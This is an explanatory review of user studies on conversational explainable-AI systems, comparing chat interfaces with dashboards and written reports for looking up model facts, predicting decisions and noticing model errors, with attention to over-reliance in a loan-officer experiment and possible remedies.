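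Chat helps people a great deal when they look things up, and choosing their own questions seems to help them predict what a model will do. In the largest of these experiments, though, people who chatted with a language model were the most likely to accept the model's mistakes.

### Looking up facts about a model

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard, using a model that predicted diabetes. Each of 45 health workers and 13 machine-learning professionals answered five multiple-choice questions with the chat and five similar ones with the dashboard. They could answer "could not determine" to any question. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

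| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, chat | Professionals, dashboard | Professionals, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

Chat was also faster, with a median of 76 seconds per question against 159 for the dashboard. The machine-learning professionals did no better with the dashboard than the health workers, which suggests that the difficulty was finding the right screen rather than understanding statistics.

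The questions were all look-ups that the software could compute answers to. One asked whether glucose mattered more than age for the prediction about patient 49, and another asked how many people the model had wrongly classed as likely to have diabetes. The results show that chat is a good way to retrieve facts about a model, but participants never had to predict a decision or judge whether one was right. About 73% of health workers said they would be more likely to use the chat than the dashboard in future, compared with 54% of the professionals. One professional preferred studying the data to "getting an answer within seconds".

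### Why TalkToModel scored 92% and then 59%

SimXAI's developers later tested TalkToModel again, with 30 lay people and the same diabetes data. Each person answered nine questions with the original system and nine with a version in which SimXAI handled the conversation but the predictive model and explanation software were unchanged. *SimXAI* reports that 59.0% of the answers people gave with the original were correct, against 92.1% with the new version. Counting "unable to answer" as wrong lowers these figures to 53.3% and 84.1%. People also needed about half as many messages per correct answer with SimXAI.

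TalkToModel therefore scored 91.8% with Slack and colleagues' health workers and 59.0% with these participants, although both studies counted only the questions people answered.

The questions probably explain much of the gap, since each team wrote a test that suited its own system. Those in the study by Slack and colleagues contained everything the program needed, as in "If patient id 293 were to decrease their bmi by five", followed by a request for the probability of diabetes. A participant could type that almost word for word. SimXAI's developers included follow-ups such as what the model would predict if "it" went down to some value, where "it" was the feature in the previous question. They wanted to test how well each system kept track of the conversation, which they already regarded as a weakness of TalkToModel.

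The participants also differed, and a nurse may spot an absurd glucose figure that a lay person would accept. Nobody has put the same questions to both kinds of participant, so it's unclear how much of the 33-point gap comes from the questions and how much from the people.

When the original TalkToModel misled participants, they usually submitted a wrong answer instead of giving up on the question. With that system, participants gave 238 answers, 100 of them wrong, and chose "unable to answer" 24 times. With SimXAI, they gave 246 answers, 19 of them wrong, and also chose "unable to answer" 24 times. Some participants using the original system may have been guessing, but participants still rated the accuracy of its replies at 3.63 out of 5.

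Dashboard users pick the feature from a menu, so nobody has to work out what "it" refers to. The SimXAI study didn't include a dashboard, so the 92.1% figure doesn't show that chat handles follow-up questions better than a dashboard does.

### Predicting the model's decisions

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, used a simulation task, which comes closer to testing understanding. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the experiment had three phases:

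1. Participants predicted the model's output for a set of people, using only common sense.
2. They studied further cases with the model's predictions and explanations. After each one, they predicted the output for a slightly altered version of the case.
3. They predicted the original set again, without help.

One group got all the explanations for a case at once in a written report. The other group picked questions from a list rather than typing them, and the answers appeared one at a time in a chat window. Both formats covered the same content, including counterfactuals from DiCE.

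The groups did about equally well in the first phase, but the people who had picked their own questions did better in the last. Based on the published test statistic, a random person from that group would outscore a random person from the other about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The people who had picked their questions didn't feel they understood the model better, and they were no more confident in their predictions.

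The main doubt concerns the participants Mindlin and colleagues excluded. They recruited 200 people and analysed data from 107. They removed people who rushed, didn't finish or failed attention checks. They also removed people who justified their final predictions by "work-life balance", a random feature that the researchers had added and that the explanations always listed as the least important. Someone who cited it may have been careless, but may also have misunderstood the explanations, and the experiment was supposed to measure misunderstanding. If the written report confused more people than the question list did, or the reverse, this filter would have distorted the comparison.

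The result supports letting people choose what to ask, but it doesn't show that they need to ask in their own words. A lender could offer the same choice with a few buttons. The benefit may also have come from reading less at a time, since the report group had to look through all the answers at once.

Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 participants who improved most with the 15 who improved least. The first group asked more questions, especially about what would happen if a single feature changed, and typically started by asking which features mattered most. The second group more often started with the effect of a single feature. This doesn't prove that the questions caused the improvement, because keen participants probably both ask and learn more. Oddly, both groups rated the answers about changing one feature as the least useful.

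A trial run with 80 computer science students used medical data in which every feature was a number. The numbers were as hard to learn from as they had been in the drink-driving study. The students struggled to remember the thresholds, which differed from case to case, so the researchers switched to mostly categorical data.

### Help with reading an explanation

People sometimes can't use an explanation because they don't know how to read it. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested whether a conversation solves this. They showed 120 people five pictures that three image classifiers had labelled identically. The classifiers differed in accuracy (84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% on a standard test). The explanations highlighted the parts of each picture that each classifier had relied on, and participants had to pick the most accurate classifier from the highlighting alone.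 In one example, the best classifier used the head and body of a Siamese cat and ignored the background.

Half the participants then asked questions in a chat they thought was with a program, though a human expert typed the replies. The rest spent 15 minutes rereading the explanation. Everybody then took the test again. Some participants had seen highlighting from LIME, and others had seen a heat map from Grad-CAM.

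| Picked the best classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, rereading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM, rereading | 81% | 79% |

Guessing would give 33%, so people shown LIME's highlighting could hardly use it at first. Many had to ask what a deep-learning model was, what the colours meant or how the method worked, which they couldn't have learned by rereading the same page. The expert could also adjust each reply to the person asking. The experiment therefore compared private tutoring with no teaching, and a program would probably do less well than the expert.

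The group's next study replaced the expert with a program. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, started from LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles both text and images. They had it write thousands of conversations about explanations, used a detector to remove statements that seemed false, including a claim that Grad-CAM has no limitations, and trained it on the rest, repeating the process several times. They tested the final system, EMCEE, with 60 people in three groups of 20. The table averages the results over four explanation methods. For the last row, three annotators checked 30 replies from each system.

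| | Rereading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the best classifier, before | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Picked the best classifier, after | 47% | 54% | 67% |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7), before | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7), after | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Replies judged factually correct | – | 72% | 83% |

EMCEE clearly helped people use the explanations, but about one in six of its replies was wrong. People who talked to the untrained LLaVA-1.5 felt they understood more, even though over a quarter of its checked replies were wrong.

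In both studies, the researchers chose pictures for which the better classifiers had the more sensible explanations. Trust in the explanations also rose after the conversations. That trust was justified here, but the same conversation could raise trust in an explanation that misrepresents its model. Conversation might also help a lender less, because "2 years in the job instead of 1" is much easier to understand than a heat map.

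### Noticing when the model is wrong

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested reliance on a model by having 306 people act as loan officers and judge ten applications, each described by 11 features. Participants decided on each application alone, then saw the model's advice and could change their decision. The advice was wrong for three of the ten applications.

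One group saw only the advice. The other four could also look at explanations from the same five methods, including counterfactuals. Of these four, one group used a dashboard, one used a chat operated by buttons, one used a version of that chat that steered people back to their own reasons, and one typed questions to an agent based on GPT-4.

| Average result | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
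|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Decided correctly overall | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Minutes spent on the study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four kinds of interface made people follow the model's advice more often. When the model was wrong and they had been right, they were much more likely to switch to its answer. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the small differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Someone who always copied the model would have been right 70% of the time, more often than the average person in any group.

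An accurate explanation can have this effect. Suppose the applicant has been in the job for two years, but a typing mistake records it as one. The officer remembers interviewing the applicant, believes they have two years in the job, and decides to approve. The model advises refusal. When the officer asks why, the chat replies that the applicant has one year in the job and would have needed two. This is how the model decided, and it sounds like a good reason, so the officer changes a correct decision to a wrong one.

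Only the GPT-4 chat was reliably worse than the dashboard at helping people keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. The button chat did not differ reliably from the dashboard. The measure is rough because each participant saw only three pieces of wrong advice, and a case counted only if the participant had first judged the application correctly alone. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan.

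He and colleagues found no reliable difference between the conversational interface and the dashboard in people's ratings of their own understanding, and they conclude in their results section that the hypothesis of better understanding had no support. Their abstract nevertheless states that the conversational interface gave users a better understanding of the system, and *SimXAI* cites the study as evidence that conversation improves understanding.

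He and colleagues also used an objective measure. They asked participants to name the three features that had most influenced their decisions and compared these with the features that mattered most to the model. The GPT-4 group did reliably worse on this than the other three groups with explanations. The measure shows whether people used the model's reasons, which isn't quite the same as understanding them, since an officer who understood the model and rightly distrusted it would score badly. But the GPT-4 group followed the model's advice as often as any other group, so its low score suggests that people accepted the model's conclusions without using its reasons.

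In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), people managed to correct a faulty model. The researchers deliberately trained a model of hourly bicycle rentals on too little data, so it made errors such as expecting more rentals in high winds. All 42 participants saw its predictions and charts of how each feature affected the predictions. Some could also ask a language model about the charts, while the others had a fixed set of written questions and answers. Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and got feedback on each. Then they predicted new cases without feedback or help.

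| Average result | Chat | Fixed questions and answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

Both groups beat the model, and chat did no better than the written answers. Because the differences were so small, Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger study would change the result. They may be right, but with 42 people the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, and participants made little use of either kind of help. Participants also had advantages that those in the loan study lacked. The researchers had warned them that the model was faulty and showed them its mistakes, and most people know without any explanation that fewer people cycle in very strong wind. Every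 group had either the chat or the written answers, so the experiment can't show whether the help made any difference.

### Background knowledge that makes a wrong model convincing

A chatbot can add general knowledge to its explanations, such as that lenders like to see a regular income. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, Feustel, Schindler and colleagues studied how this affects people's judgment of a model. Their 80 participants filled in a form about a credit application or diabetes risk, received a prediction and discussed it with a chatbot. Half of them unknowingly received predictions from a model trained on data in which the researchers had reversed every outcome, so its predictions were systematically wrong. Each person had two conversations, and the chatbot could offer background arguments about the features in only one of them.

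The researchers expected the arguments to expose the reversed model. But after they corrected for multiple comparisons, the only reliable difference in people's judgments of the models was that, in the credit scenario, people who had asked for background arguments agreed with the reversed model more (4.15 out of 5) than people who hadn't (3.30). A likely reason is that the arguments explain why a feature matters to lenders, so they can seem to support even a model that uses the feature backwards. An officer who reads that lenders care about debt may agree with the model without checking whether it rewards debt or penalises it.

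The finding rests on 13 conversations with background arguments and 27 without. People chose whether to ask for the arguments, so those who asked may already have been inclined to agree with the model. The finding is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

People also used counterfactuals less often when background knowledge was available, in 36% of conversations compared with 71% without it. This was partly because the chatbot, after showing the main features, offered a counterfactual only if it had no background knowledge to give. A lender that copied this design could leave applicants knowing why banks dislike debt in general but not what would have changed their own decision.

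### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the over-reliance in their study came from an illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate their own understanding. An officer who has looked at a chart and a counterfactual may feel that they understand the model and stop checking it. Fluent replies from a language model would strengthen that feeling.

Some of their evidence is consistent with this. People who gave higher ratings to their own understanding, their trust and the explanations also over-relied on the model more. People who had the dashboard or either of the button-based chats found the model more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its advice.

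Other evidence doesn't fit the idea that the illusion caused the over-reliance. If it had, the GPT-4 group, which over-relied most, should also have trusted the model most. Its trust ratings were instead slightly, though not reliably, lower than those of the other groups with explanations. People who generally tend to trust automated systems also gave higher ratings for understanding and trust and followed the advice more often, which could produce the correlations without any illusion.

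He and colleagues didn't measure the illusion of understanding itself, which would require comparing how well people think they understand a model with how well they do on a test. Mindlin and colleagues measured both and found the opposite of an illusion, since participants who picked questions understood more than the others but didn't feel that they did.

There are simpler explanations for the loan result. An explanation of a refusal consists mostly of reasons to refuse, so an officer who would approve the loan hears little to support that view. Tiredness may also have played a part. The GPT-4 group spent almost three times as long on the study as the group with only the advice, and people may stop arguing with the model after an hour. Researchers could test this by checking whether people gave way more often on later applications. To test for the illusion, they could ask participants to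 rate their understanding, have them predict a few of the model's decisions, show them their scores and ask for the rating again. A sharp fall in the ratings would reveal the illusion, and if the illusion caused the loan result, those people should then rely on the model less.

### Remedies

A common proposal is to make people think before they see the model's advice. He and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such measures reduced over-reliance. But deciding first doesn't seem to be enough. In the study by He and colleagues, all participants recorded a decision before they saw any advice, and those given explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when the model disagreed.

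The more ambitious steered chat in the same study drew on Miller's later idea of "evaluative AI", in which a system gives people evidence for and against their own judgments. The chat guided each person back to the three features they had named as most important to their first decision. If an officer had named income, for instance, the chat offered to show how income affected the model's decisions in general. When it displayed the model's main factors, it also compared them with the officer's three.

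The steered chat made no reliable difference. People kept a right answer against wrong advice 26% of the time, compared with 23% in the ordinary button chat, and their trust was no better matched to the model's performance. One reason may be that the steered chat still displayed the model's recommendation. Telling an officer that their reasons differ from the model's can make them doubt either the model or themselves. A version that set out the evidence for approval and for refusal without recommending either would be a fairer test of the idea.

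Teaching people where a model fails looks more promising. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a tutorial on a model's limitations reduced over-reliance. The people who beat the bicycle model had also seen it fail in half of their practice cases. A lender could train new loan officers on past applications, including some the model got wrong. The share of mistakes should be realistic, though. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that showing so many errors may have distorted participants' view of the model's reliability.

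Feustel and colleagues suggest that a system should signal uncertainty when the model's confidence is low. This would not help with the mistyped application, since the model's confidence can be high even when an input figure is wrong. To catch the error, the officer needs to see the input figures, as an applicant does, and compare them with the documents.

For a refused applicant, who isn't taking advice as a loan officer is, the nearest thing to over-reliance is accepting a refusal based on a mistake. None of these experiments tested that, but the results for loan officers suggest that a smooth, well-explained refusal could make an applicant less likely to object. That is another reason to show applicants their figures before any explanation, while they are still inclined to argue.
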